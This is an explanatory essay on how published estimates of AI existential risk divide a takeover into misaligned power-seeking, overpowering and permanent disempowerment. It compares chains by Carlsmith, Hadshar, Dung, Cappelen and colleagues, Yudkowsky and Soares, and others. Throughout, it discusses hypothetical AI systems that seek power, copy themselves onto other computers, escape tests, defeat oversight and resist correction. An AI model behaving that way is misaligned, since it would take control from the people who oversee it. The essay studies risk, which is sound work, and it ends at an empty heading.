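# How AI risk estimates divide a takeover into power-seeking, overpowering and permanent disempowerment

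## Risk chains and the three events in a takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world at the expense of the humans who built them. People who worry about it usually imagine a sequence in which somebody builds very capable systems, the systems have the wrong objectives, they try to gain power, they succeed, and humans never get it back. Many writers estimate the probability of such a sequence by dividing it into premises and giving each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. This is called a *risk chain*, and multiplying its probabilities gives the estimate for the whole sequence. Carlsmith (2021), working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith raised this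 figure to more than 10% the following year.

The early premises of a risk chain mostly concern technology and incentives. Its *takeover part* begins once misaligned systems (roughly, systems pursuing objectives their designers did not intend) are in use, and ends when humanity permanently loses power. A *split chain* covers this part with two or more separate premises. A *folded chain* uses one premise, or builds some of this part into a definition, for instance by defining the dangerous system as one that could already defeat everybody.

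### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. If you roll two dice, the chance that the first shows a six is one in six. If you know that the dice add up to nine, the chance is one in four, because only four equally likely rolls add up to nine and one of them starts with a six (Xiao, 2025, *Conditional Probability and Multiplication Rule*, university lecture notes).

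Suppose commuters leave 1,000 bicycles outside a station for a year. Thieves try to steal 200 of them and succeed with 100, and 90 of those never return to their owners. The probability of an attempt is 20%, the probability of success given an attempt is 50%, and the probability that the owner never recovers the bicycle given a successful theft is 90%. The product of the three is 9%, which matches the 90 lost bicycles out of 1,000 because the intermediate counts cancel in 200/1000 × 100/200 × 90/100.

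For any three events A, B and C, the general statement is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the *chain rule*, also called the multiplication rule, and it extends to any number of events. Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier events have happened. The events need not be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out about their own version in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A random passer-by would have little hope of getting through a decent bicycle lock, but the 50% above describes people who decided to try, many of whom brought tools and chose a weak lock. An owner who used the passer-by's odds would greatly underestimate the overall probability. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that strategically sophisticated AI systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail.

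The wording of a premise therefore matters before anyone assigns it a probability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Carlsmith's six premises as unconditional claims. That form suits a philosopher who wants to dispute them one at a time, but the probabilities of unconditional claims can't simply be multiplied together.

If the owner skips the steps and directly estimates how likely a bicycle is to be permanently lost to theft, the answer has to be 9% again, because the question concerns the same 90 bicycles. If a thief has to beat the lock and then get past a guard, the 50% might be split into 80% and 62.5%, and the total stays at 9%. A perfectly consistent estimator who keeps the events fixed gets the same total however many steps the chain has.

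### The three events

The takeover part has the same shape as the theft: an attempt, a success, and a loss that nobody ever makes good.

*Misaligned power-seeking* is an AI system's unintended effort to gain or keep power that arises from problems with its objectives. "Power" here means anything, such as money, computing resources, control over infrastructure or not being switched off, that helps an agent pursue a wide range of aims. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals the company's money in some clever way. Misalignment resembles the theft, whereas a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price resembles the bad presentation. The trading system's behavior is also unintended, but it is pursuing the right objective badly.

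Plenty of misaligned behaviour involves no power-seeking. Carlsmith's report gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only town A when its designers wanted it to supply both A and B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does not hack into extra computers to improve its planning or resist engineers who remove its influence over the grid. A system that grabs power because its operator told it to may be just as dangerous, but it also falls outside the definition of misaligned power-seeking, since the operator intended the result.

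Carlsmith applies the argument to *APS systems*, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. "Planning" means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. "Strategically aware" means that the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition easy to meet, and admits that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in aggregate. The definition therefore leaves open whether a system will seek power and whether it would succeed.

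*Overpowering* happens when misaligned power-seeking succeeds against human opposition, so that humans collectively lose control. An attempt can easily fail, because humans may notice it and stop or reverse it, which Carlsmith calls *correction*. Correction is easy if a laboratory catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but it would be hard if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. An early, containable attempt that reveals the problem is a *warning shot*. Correction can also fail without leading to overpowering, when humans cannot dislodge the systems but keep part of the world under their own control.

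The word "collectively" means that no single system has to take over on its own. Carlsmith compares this to how chimpanzees have lost out to humans, even though no one person or institution rules the world. Many misaligned systems could disempower humans in the same way, even while competing with each other.

This separates overpowering from a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate the world despite all opposition. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, or the threat of it. Overpowering is an event, whereas a decisive strategic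 advantage is a position that its holder might never use. Overpowering could also happen without anyone holding that position, either through many systems acting at once or through an attack that wrecks human civilisation and the attacker along with it.

*Permanent disempowerment* is a loss of power by nearly all humans that they can never reverse. Suppose AI systems seize the power grids, banks and weapons of most countries and hold them for six years. Then the AI systems' hardware starts to fail, they cannot replace it without human labour, and humans retake control. That would be overpowering but not permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the same boundary. They require that surviving humans lose both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it, so a "finite interruption of control" is not enough. They also warn against confusing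 an estimate with an outcome, since a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a loss irreversible. People living through the fifth year of such a takeover might have no way to tell whether it was permanent.

Applied to these events, the chain rule reads

P(all three) = P(power-seeking) × P(overpowering given power-seeking) × P(permanent disempowerment given overpowering)

The last condition can leave out power-seeking, because overpowering includes it by definition. For the same reason, someone who estimates the probability of overpowering directly should not then lower that estimate for the chance that the systems never seek power.

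### Whether the outcome is a catastrophe

Whether each of the three events happens is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to forecast. Calling the result an *existential catastrophe* adds a value judgement, because the term means an event that drastically and lastingly reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith, who takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, makes this judgement a separate premise.

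The argument needs a separate premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe because people can accept every earlier premise and still reject that one. Thorstad, who labels the last three premises Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, lists some grounds for denying only the last. A future without humans might not be worse, on the view that creating new people does not improve the world. Or our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than us. Carlsmith allows that the loss would be smaller if the systems in charge tended to build a good future, but thinks that permanent and unintended disempowerment would very likely be catastrophic. The word "unintended" matters because Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, so long as humans choose it knowingly.

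An existential catastrophe can also happen without a takeover, for example if people use AI to do enormous harm. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes, alongside permanent disempowerment. An author's published probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" can therefore be higher than their probability of a takeover, or lower if they think some takeovers would turn out well.

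### Why totals move anyway

In practice, totals often shift when someone restructures a chain. The chain rule can't cause this, so the shift must come from a change in the events, the routes to the outcome that the chain covers, or the quality of the conditional estimates.

Two estimates can easily use the same words for different events. If one person estimates the probability of "an AI takeover" and another estimates power-seeking, overpowering and permanent disempowerment in turn, the first may well count the six-year takeover described above, while the second will leave it out because it isn't permanent. Their totals will then differ even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.

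Routes drop out because a chain multiplies along a single path. The 9% for the bicycles leaves out any that station staff cut loose and scrap. In the case of AI, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems one at a time, each handover reasonable in itself, until no realistic way back remains. Humans end up permanently disempowered although no system made a bid for power. The full probability is a sum:

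P(permanent disempowerment) = P(it happens by way of overpowering) + P(it happens some other way)

Sienicki and Sienicki write a similar sum for existential outcomes with and without a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and they insist that anyone who drops the second term must explicitly assume it is zero. Carlsmith accepts that the six-premise total is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, systems too limited to count as APS might seek power, or somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases, and calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". A single broad question tends to cover more of these routes, which is a good reason for a folded total to be higher.

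Bad conditional estimates are harder to spot. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while the prediction-market estimate was 74%. Yudkowsky grants that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy, but thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 in the late primaries instead of a Trump who had already beaten expectations four times. He thinks this mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know that each estimate should assume the earlier stages were passed, because imagining a surprise shifts our beliefs less than living through one.

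People also tend to give middling probabilities. Someone who never assigns more than 90% to any premise cannot get above about 53% for a six-premise chain, however strong the case. In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith worried about this effect in the six-premise argument, since the number of premises an author includes can be arbitrary.

Some commenters under Yudkowsky's post disputed that this is a fallacy, objecting that the name lets critics dismiss a multi-step estimate without showing which of its numbers is wrong. Someone quoted in the same discussion recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, used the method all the time. Carlsmith points out that folding an argument into very few premises also makes it easy to overlook how many separate things have to happen. A person who answers 30% to "will AI permanently disempower humanity?" may not have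 considered that the systems have to try to take power, succeed, and then keep it permanently. That mistake would push a folded estimate up, while reluctance to assign high conditional probabilities pushes a split one down. Knowing that both biases exist does not tell you which estimate is closer to the truth.

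## Finding the three events in published chains

Published risk chains rarely have a premise labelled "overpowering", and different authors use "disempowerment" for different outcomes. A reader can find where an event belongs in a chain by imagining a future in which everything up to that event happens but the event doesn't, then checking which premise is false. If the same premise is false when either of two events is missing, the author has combined those events. Sometimes the false premise is an early one that seemed to be about technology, usually because a definition includes part of the takeover.

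Four imaginary futures are enough to sort out most chains:

- In the *no-attempt* future, companies and governments use misaligned systems everywhere, but the systems never go after power. Carlsmith's grid controller would be typical.
- In the *failed-attempt* future, misaligned systems go after power and humans stop them.
- In the *six-year takeover* described earlier, the systems gain control of the world but humans take it back.
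- In the *comfortable takeover*, the systems gain control and keep it for ever, but most humans live pleasant lives under them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith lists the premises under the words "By 2070". Each premise after the first has a vertical bar followed by the earlier premises it assumes, so "| (1)–(3)" means "given that premises 1 to 3 are true". The table shortens the wording and adds a running product.

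| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
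| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, collectively causing more than about $1 trillion of damage, because of problems with their objectives | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last product is the total, about 5%. When Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% in 2022, the note in the report gave only the new total, so it is unclear whether the increase came from the takeover part or from the premises before it. Carlsmith treats all of these numbers as rough. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations stood out.

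Premise 1 is a forecast about technology, and Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to use their own number. Someone who thinks APS systems are already feasible would enter 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if the other figures stay the same. Carlsmith gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without anything that both plans and understands power. "Incentives" has a broad meaning here. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

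Premise 3 only compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, though it is easy to misread as a claim that misaligned systems will exist. It could be true even if everybody understood the difficulty, held back, and never deployed a misaligned system. The takeover part starts once misaligned systems are in use, so it begins somewhere within premise 4.

For that premise to hold, somebody must deploy misaligned systems, the systems must encounter circumstances in which they seek power, and the damage must total more than about $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. For comparison, Carlsmith cites estimates of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

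Premise 4 is false in the no-attempt future. It is also false if an attempt fails and humans stop it before it does too much damage. Suppose misaligned systems steal $50 billion from banks before their operators shut them down, and nothing worse ever happens. Premise 4 is then false. If they do $3 trillion of damage before the shutdown instead, premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false. The chance that humans correct the problem therefore affects both premises. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, and his 35% probability that premise 4 is false includes the chance that people respond to them well enough. A reader who then lowers the probability of premise 5 because humans would learn from small early incidents is counting the same response twice.

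The threshold sets where premise 4 ends and premise 5 begins. It excludes very few takeovers, since a takeover of the world would almost certainly count as high-impact. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment (65% × 40%). If someone dropped the threshold and put the chance of unintended power-seeking of any size at 95%, they would have to lower premise 5 from 40% to about 27% to keep the same 26%, because many of the attempts now counted would be small.

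Premise 5 combines overpowering and permanent disempowerment. It is false if humans contain the systems after trillions of dollars of damage, and also in the six-year takeover. The 40% could reflect a 50% chance of overpowering and an 80% chance that the loss is then permanent, or an 80% chance of overpowering and a 50% chance of permanence. Two people with those views would report the same number but disagree about whether it was worth preparing to recover from a takeover. Carlsmith's reasons for the figure concern how far trillion-dollar damage is from complete disempowerment, and whether the world would respond effectively at that point. None of them is about humans regaining power later, which suggests that the 40% is mostly an estimate of overpowering, with permanence more or less assumed.

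Premise 6 contains none of the three events. In the comfortable takeover, premises 1 to 5 are true and only premise 6 is in doubt. Removing premise 6 would raise Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

The argument also circulates in shorter wordings. In the report's own summary, the problem scales to "the full disempowerment of humanity", without the word "permanent", and Thorstad quotes the premise in that form in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. "Full" describes how much power humans lose, but not for how long. The six-year takeover therefore satisfies the short wording but not the long one, so anyone estimating the premise should use the complete list. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), Carlsmith announced another condensed version, less than half the length of the original, as a chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*.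 The original also has an appendix with a three-premise version, which combines the whole takeover part into one step.

### The same argument in Hadshar's terms

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, restated the argument in order to compare it with the evidence. Hadshar, who wrote the review for the research group AI Impacts, uses four main claims called preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences, and divides three of them into sub-claims. An appendix sets these beside Carlsmith's premises:

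| Carlsmith's premise | Hadshar's counterpart |
|---|---|
| "By 2070" | Timelines: the relevant systems arrive in the not-too-distant future |
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness |
| 2. Incentives | None |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | Misalignment, by way of specification gaming or goal misgeneralization |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | Power-seeking |
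| 5. Permanent disempowerment of nearly everybody | Disempowerment |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |

Specification gaming happens when a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from the one they intended. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards.

Hadshar points out that the claims are closely related to Carlsmith's premises but not identical. The differences matter when moving probabilities from one list to the other. The power-seeking claim is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. It has no damage threshold, so a system that quietly copied itself onto one spare server would make it true. Someone might reasonably give this claim 95% and then, following the table, use Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment.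 That produces 38% for the takeover part instead of 26%. The increase comes entirely from applying a success rate for attempts that cause trillion-dollar damage to attempts of every size.

The row above has a similar gap. Hadshar claims that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, whereas Carlsmith's premise 3 only compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones. If developers find alignment very hard and give up on building such systems altogether, Carlsmith's premise is true but Hadshar's claim is false.

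The headings in Hadshar's chain also separate the three events less clearly than the sub-claims do. The heading for the preconditions requires some systems to be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk", but the sub-claim about capabilities only requires them to perform many important tasks at or above human level. A system that can do the work of an accountant, a translator and a programmer could meet that sub-claim and still be quite easy to contain. If humans defeat the systems in the failed-attempt future, a reader working from the sub-claims will conclude that disempowerment was false, while a reader working from the headings might conclude that the systems were never capable enough. The second reading moves part of the overpowering question into the preconditions. The heading for the consequences also omits the word "permanent", which appears only in its sub-claims.

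The sub-claims in Hadshar's review have the same structure as Carlsmith's, with one step for power-seeking and another that combines overpowering with permanent disempowerment. The review assigns no probabilities, and it covers the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking but not the evidence on whether power-seeking would succeed.

### Dung puts success into the word "capable"

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has four main premises:

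1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible to build such AI, incentives and coordination problems mean that somebody will.
3. Because alignment is a hard technical problem and many actors might build powerful AI, some of the powerful AI will be misaligned.
4. Because disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, such AI will try to do it.

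The last step before the conclusion is that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so by 2100, humanity will be disempowered by 2100.

Premise 4 is false in the no-attempt future, so power-seeking has its own premise. In the failed-attempt future, the systems tried to take power, but humanity kept it. This fits the argument only if the systems that tried were not capable of disempowering humanity. Overpowering therefore has no premise in the takeover part, because it is part of the definition of the AI. Anyone who doubts that an attempt would succeed has to express that doubt in premise 1 or in the premises about whether somebody builds AI of that kind.

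Whether the last step is certain depends on what "capable" means. In the ordinary sense, a good footballer is capable of scoring a penalty but still misses some. With that meaning, the last step isn't certain and needs a probability like the others. Success follows automatically only if "capable" means that the system would win against whatever opposition it actually met, including monitoring, armies and other AI systems. Premise 1 is then a demanding claim, and much of it is about the state of the world's defences.

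Matthew Barnett raised a related point in a comment on Leong (2024), a forum post that shared the paper under the same title. He argued that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. Inventing a gun doesn't make you very powerful if other people could have guns too, and being very smart gives no overwhelming advantage in a world full of very smart agents. A system that could have overpowered everybody in 2024 might be harmless in 2090, so you can't really estimate premise 1 by looking at the AI alone.

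Dung's premise 4 is also stronger than Carlsmith's. Suppose some AI systems stole two trillion dollars' worth of computing power to pursue an odd objective and sought nothing further. They would satisfy Carlsmith's premise 4, and his premise 5 would cover whether things got any worse. They would not satisfy Dung's premise 4, because they never tried to disempower humanity. Someone with consistent beliefs about the future should thus give the two premises different probabilities, although each is the "power-seeking" premise of its chain.

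The conclusion is about permanent disempowerment, such as human extinction, so the ability in premise 1 has to be an ability to disempower humanity permanently. In both the six-year takeover and the failed attempt, the systems would have lacked this ability.

Barnett's main complaint was that "disempowerment" is vague. It could cover a future in which humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are generally well treated, or one of perpetual impoverishment and oppression. Barnett considers the prosperous future acceptable and more or less the default, and thinks the oppressive one is much worse and less likely. Dung agreed that the notion could have been clearer, and replied that it fits the oppressive version, "mainly, perpetual oppression or extinction". On that definition, a takeover that leaves humans prosperous is not disempowerment. The definition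 therefore already includes most of the judgement that Carlsmith isolates in premise 6, and the word "perpetual" makes permanence part of it too.

Dung thinks the ambiguity affects only premise 4, since an AI inclined to compromise with humans might leave them a small share of the world's income without oppressing them. It seems to affect premise 1 too, because an AI economy could outgrow the human one through ordinary trade, which is probably easier than oppressing or killing everybody while they resist.

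The events also differ in where the AI's motives come from. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Dung says that if enough people become able to build such AI, some of them will intentionally release systems that try to disempower humanity. Barnett finds this implausible because large companies and governments would build such AI first, and their systems would have a stake in preventing it. A system released for that purpose could make Dung's conclusion true, but it would not count as misaligned power-seeking, so Carlsmith's total excludes it.

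### Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The whole takeover part is inside the second premise. But the three philosophers don't estimate that premise directly. They list four "survival stories", each of which makes one of the premises false:

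- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research into such systems.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: humans can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have that goal.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the calculation to tossing four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity tosses them one at a time, survives if any lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. Multiplying the four chances of tails gives the probability of destruction, which is the chain rule again, applied to failures of protection instead of steps towards disaster.

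The paper works through the calculation for several imaginary people. The first four columns of figures below give the chance of survival through each story if the earlier stories fail. The final column is not in the original. It multiplies only the chances that alignment and oversight fail, which gives the probability of the second premise.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Humanity destroyed, given extremely powerful AI |
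|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% | 81% |

(The formula in the caption of their table multiplies the survival probabilities themselves. That must be a slip, because it would give the strong optimist a 66% chance of destruction.)

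The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and ends up with a probability of destruction about 6,600 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's position is inappropriate given the difficulties each story faces, and that the risk is hard to ignore on more moderate views.

So the chain looks completely folded, but its estimate is partly split. Matching the failure of alignment to power-seeking and the failure of oversight to overpowering works for the no-attempt future, in which the alignment story is true. It works less well for the failed attempt, because the right match depends on why the attempt failed. If monitoring and off switches caught a system that could otherwise have destroyed everybody, oversight saved humanity. If the system was too weak, it was never extremely powerful and the first premise is false. Cappelen and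 colleagues define "extremely powerful" as having "the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival", and argue that systems of roughly human-level intelligence might qualify. Being able to threaten humanity's survival doesn't guarantee success, which is why oversight has a role in this chain but no counterpart in Dung's.

The oversight category also includes some odd cases. In one, several misaligned systems fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in stable conflict with each other. The philosophers treat this as a limiting case of oversight, even though no human is detecting or disabling anything.

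The match fails completely for the comfortable takeover. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four bad outcomes. Extinction eliminates human life. Near-extinction drastically reduces the population over thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a loss of control, the systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives. The first three count as destruction, but a loss of control does not.

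A world permanently ruled by AI systems that leave people free in private can therefore be a survival story. It falls under alignment, since the rulers' goals kept them from destroying anyone. The philosophers also describe a world where humans worship an AI that tolerates them, and one where AI seizes the Earth and humans escape to Mars or live on spaceships that forever flee its expanding territory. They acknowledge that severe restrictions on autonomy, or an escape by only a few people, might not count as survival. Still, these stories can include a successful bid for power that nobody ever reverses. A 50% chance of the alignment story therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance that AI systems leave human power alone. Someone could consistently give alignment 90% and think that an AI takeover is nearly certain.

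Destruction can also happen without any bid for power. *Defending Alignment*, Svarc's commentary on the paper, states the definition as two conditions: somebody develops extremely powerful AI, and this AI is in some non-trivial way causally responsible for extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy. The second condition is loose enough that a war humans start and fight with AI-designed weapons might meet it. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately set aside how destruction would happen, and their examples of possible means include military weapons, an engineered virus and gradual economic disempowerment.

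Svarc's central objection shows how a folded premise can hide a missing step. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will pursue long-term goals that favour some humans over others, and will therefore come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states do this too, and nobody takes it as a strong reason to think they will destroy humanity. An argument from conflict to destruction would need a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with facts about the people in charge of them. This gap would be easier to see in a split chain, because the premise that the attempt succeeds would be listed separately, with no argument to support it. However, Cappelen and colleagues argue separately that oversight would fail, and Svarc's commentary deals only with the alignment story.

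The definition of destruction includes a slightly weakened form of permanence, since extinction is permanent and near-extinction lasts for thousands of years. The definition of a loss of autonomy mentions no duration, so it isn't obvious whether a harsh six-year takeover would count. Presumably it would not, because the paper is about whether humanity survives into the far future.

The whole calculation covers a few thousand years, which raises the estimates, especially for oversight. If oversight has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at some point is about 5% over fifty years and about 86% over two thousand. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. If premise 1 is true, Carlsmith's figures give about an 8% chance of catastrophe, and the moderate optimist's give 25% once AI is extremely powerful. This difference doesn't show that the moderate optimist is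 three times as worried, because the two percentages assume different levels of capability, cover different lengths of time, and count different outcomes.

### From superintelligence straight to extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares summarize their argument in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, roughly AI that is much better than humans at almost every kind of thinking. The argument goes directly from somebody building such a system to human extinction.

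This conditional is false in all four imaginary futures: a superintelligence exists but never seeks power, it seeks power and humans stop it, humans take back control after six years, or it rules forever over people who are alive and content. If someone gives the conditional 60%, we can't tell from that number how they divide the other 40% among these futures. A person who expects superintelligence to be harmless and one who expects it to keep humans as pampered dependants could both give that answer.

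The conditional assumes that someone builds a superintelligence and ends in extinction, which together cover much of what other chains put in separate premises. Extinction makes disempowerment permanent because nobody is left to recover. The assumption of superintelligence also covers much of the overpowering step, since it is hard to see how humans would win a contest with a system much better than them at strategy, persuasion and weapons design. But many moderately capable AI systems acting together might overpower humans without any of them being superintelligent. Carlsmith's chain would count that case, while this conditional does not apply to it. The conditional also leaves out the probability that anyone builds a superintelligence, so a reader would have to multiply by that probability before comparing the result with Carlsmith's total.

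### No separate number for permanence

None of the chains examined here gives permanence a probability of its own. A formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes close enough to show what is missing. It has four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. The remaining two cover failures of alignment and of corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let humans correct it. The formula can be rearranged as

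p(doom) = p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

which is the probability of a takeover, times the probability that the AI in charge is not both well aligned and corrigible. Unusually, takeover comes before alignment, and a takeover by well-aligned, corrigible AI is the best outcome in the scheme.

"Doom" in this formula means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. But the formula counts the six-year takeover as doom even though humans recover, because transformative AI arrives, takes over and is badly aligned. Unless "takeover" already means a takeover that lasts, the formula sets the probability that a bad takeover is permanent at 100%. Someone who thinks humans would recover from one bad takeover in five would have to multiply the result by 0.8.

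Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery as a separate step. In their illustrative path to an existential outcome, a hazardous AI process has large-scale effects, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then comes "failure of preservation or recovery". They give preservation and recovery after such a catastrophe a separate symbol, but they don't assign it a value because they decline to estimate any numerical probabilities. They also mention that a permanent outcome may arrive during the catastrophe itself. Extinction is the obvious example, which may explain why authors who mainly have extinction in mind see no need for a separate recovery term, although the term matters for takeovers that leave many people alive.

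### Where each chain places the events

The table shows where a failure of each event would appear in each argument.

| Chain | Power-seeking | Overpowering | Permanence | Value judgement | Capability presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Premise 4, together with deployment and about $1 trillion of damage | Premise 5, with some correction already in premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power, with planning and strategic awareness |
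| Hadshar | Its own claim, with no damage threshold | Disempowerment sub-claim | Same sub-claim | Its own sub-claim | At or above human level on many important tasks, though the heading requires enough to pose an existential risk |
| Dung | Premise 4, as an attempt to disempower humanity | Definition of "capable" | Definition of disempowerment | Mostly in the same definition | Able to disempower humanity |
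| Cappelen and colleagues | Premise 2, mostly through the alignment story | Premise 2, mostly through the oversight story | Definition of destruction, over thousands of years | Same definition, which excludes a mere loss of control | Able to threaten humanity's survival |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Single conditional | Same conditional, largely through the meaning of superintelligence | Follows from extinction | Left to the reader, since the outcome is extinction | Superintelligence |
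| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Inside the takeover probability | Takeover probability | Definition of doom, with no term in the formula | Alignment and corrigibility probabilities, in part | Transformative AI |

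## Estimating whether AI systems will seek power, and how much

The probability that AI systems will seek power could reasonably be put at 99% or 5%, depending on what counts. If one chatbot making an unauthorised copy of itself is enough, the probability should be very high. If only attempts to take control of the whole world count, it should be much lower. Anyone making an estimate first has to decide whose behaviour counts, whether the system must be in use, how big the effort must be, and whether it must do any harm.

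### What counts as seeking power

Carlsmith's premise 4 is about "some" deployed systems, so its probability depends on how many there are. Suppose companies run 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of making a serious bid for power. If the systems behave independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them tries. If they are all copies of one model facing the same temptation, they will probably all behave alike, and the chance could be as low as 0.1%. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith treats copies of the same model as highly correlated, and thinks some correlation plausibly persists between models that different companies train in similar ways. The right figure is therefore somewhere in between, and a guess about how likely a typical system is to seek power can't be used directly as the probability of premise 4.

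It isn't always clear when a system counts as deployed. A company might use a system internally for months without selling it, or a system might break out of a test before its release. Carlsmith's report lists unintentional deployment among the routes to catastrophe that its six premises may not cover, so such an escape may not belong in the 65%. A company might also expect a system to seek power and release it anyway. Carlsmith counts the result as unintended, though he admits the distinction isn't especially principled. Excluding such cases would greatly lower the estimate of anyone who thinks reckless competition is the main danger.

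Power-seeking also varies in degree. Carlsmith's examples range from making backup copies to directly overpowering humans, and include a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as it's told. Even very simple systems seek resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the other team, but the hiders learned to lock the ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them to get past the hiders' barricades. The experiment is decent evidence that systems learn to control whatever is useful to them, but weak evidence about *misaligned* power-seeking, because nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

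### What the trillion-dollar threshold adds

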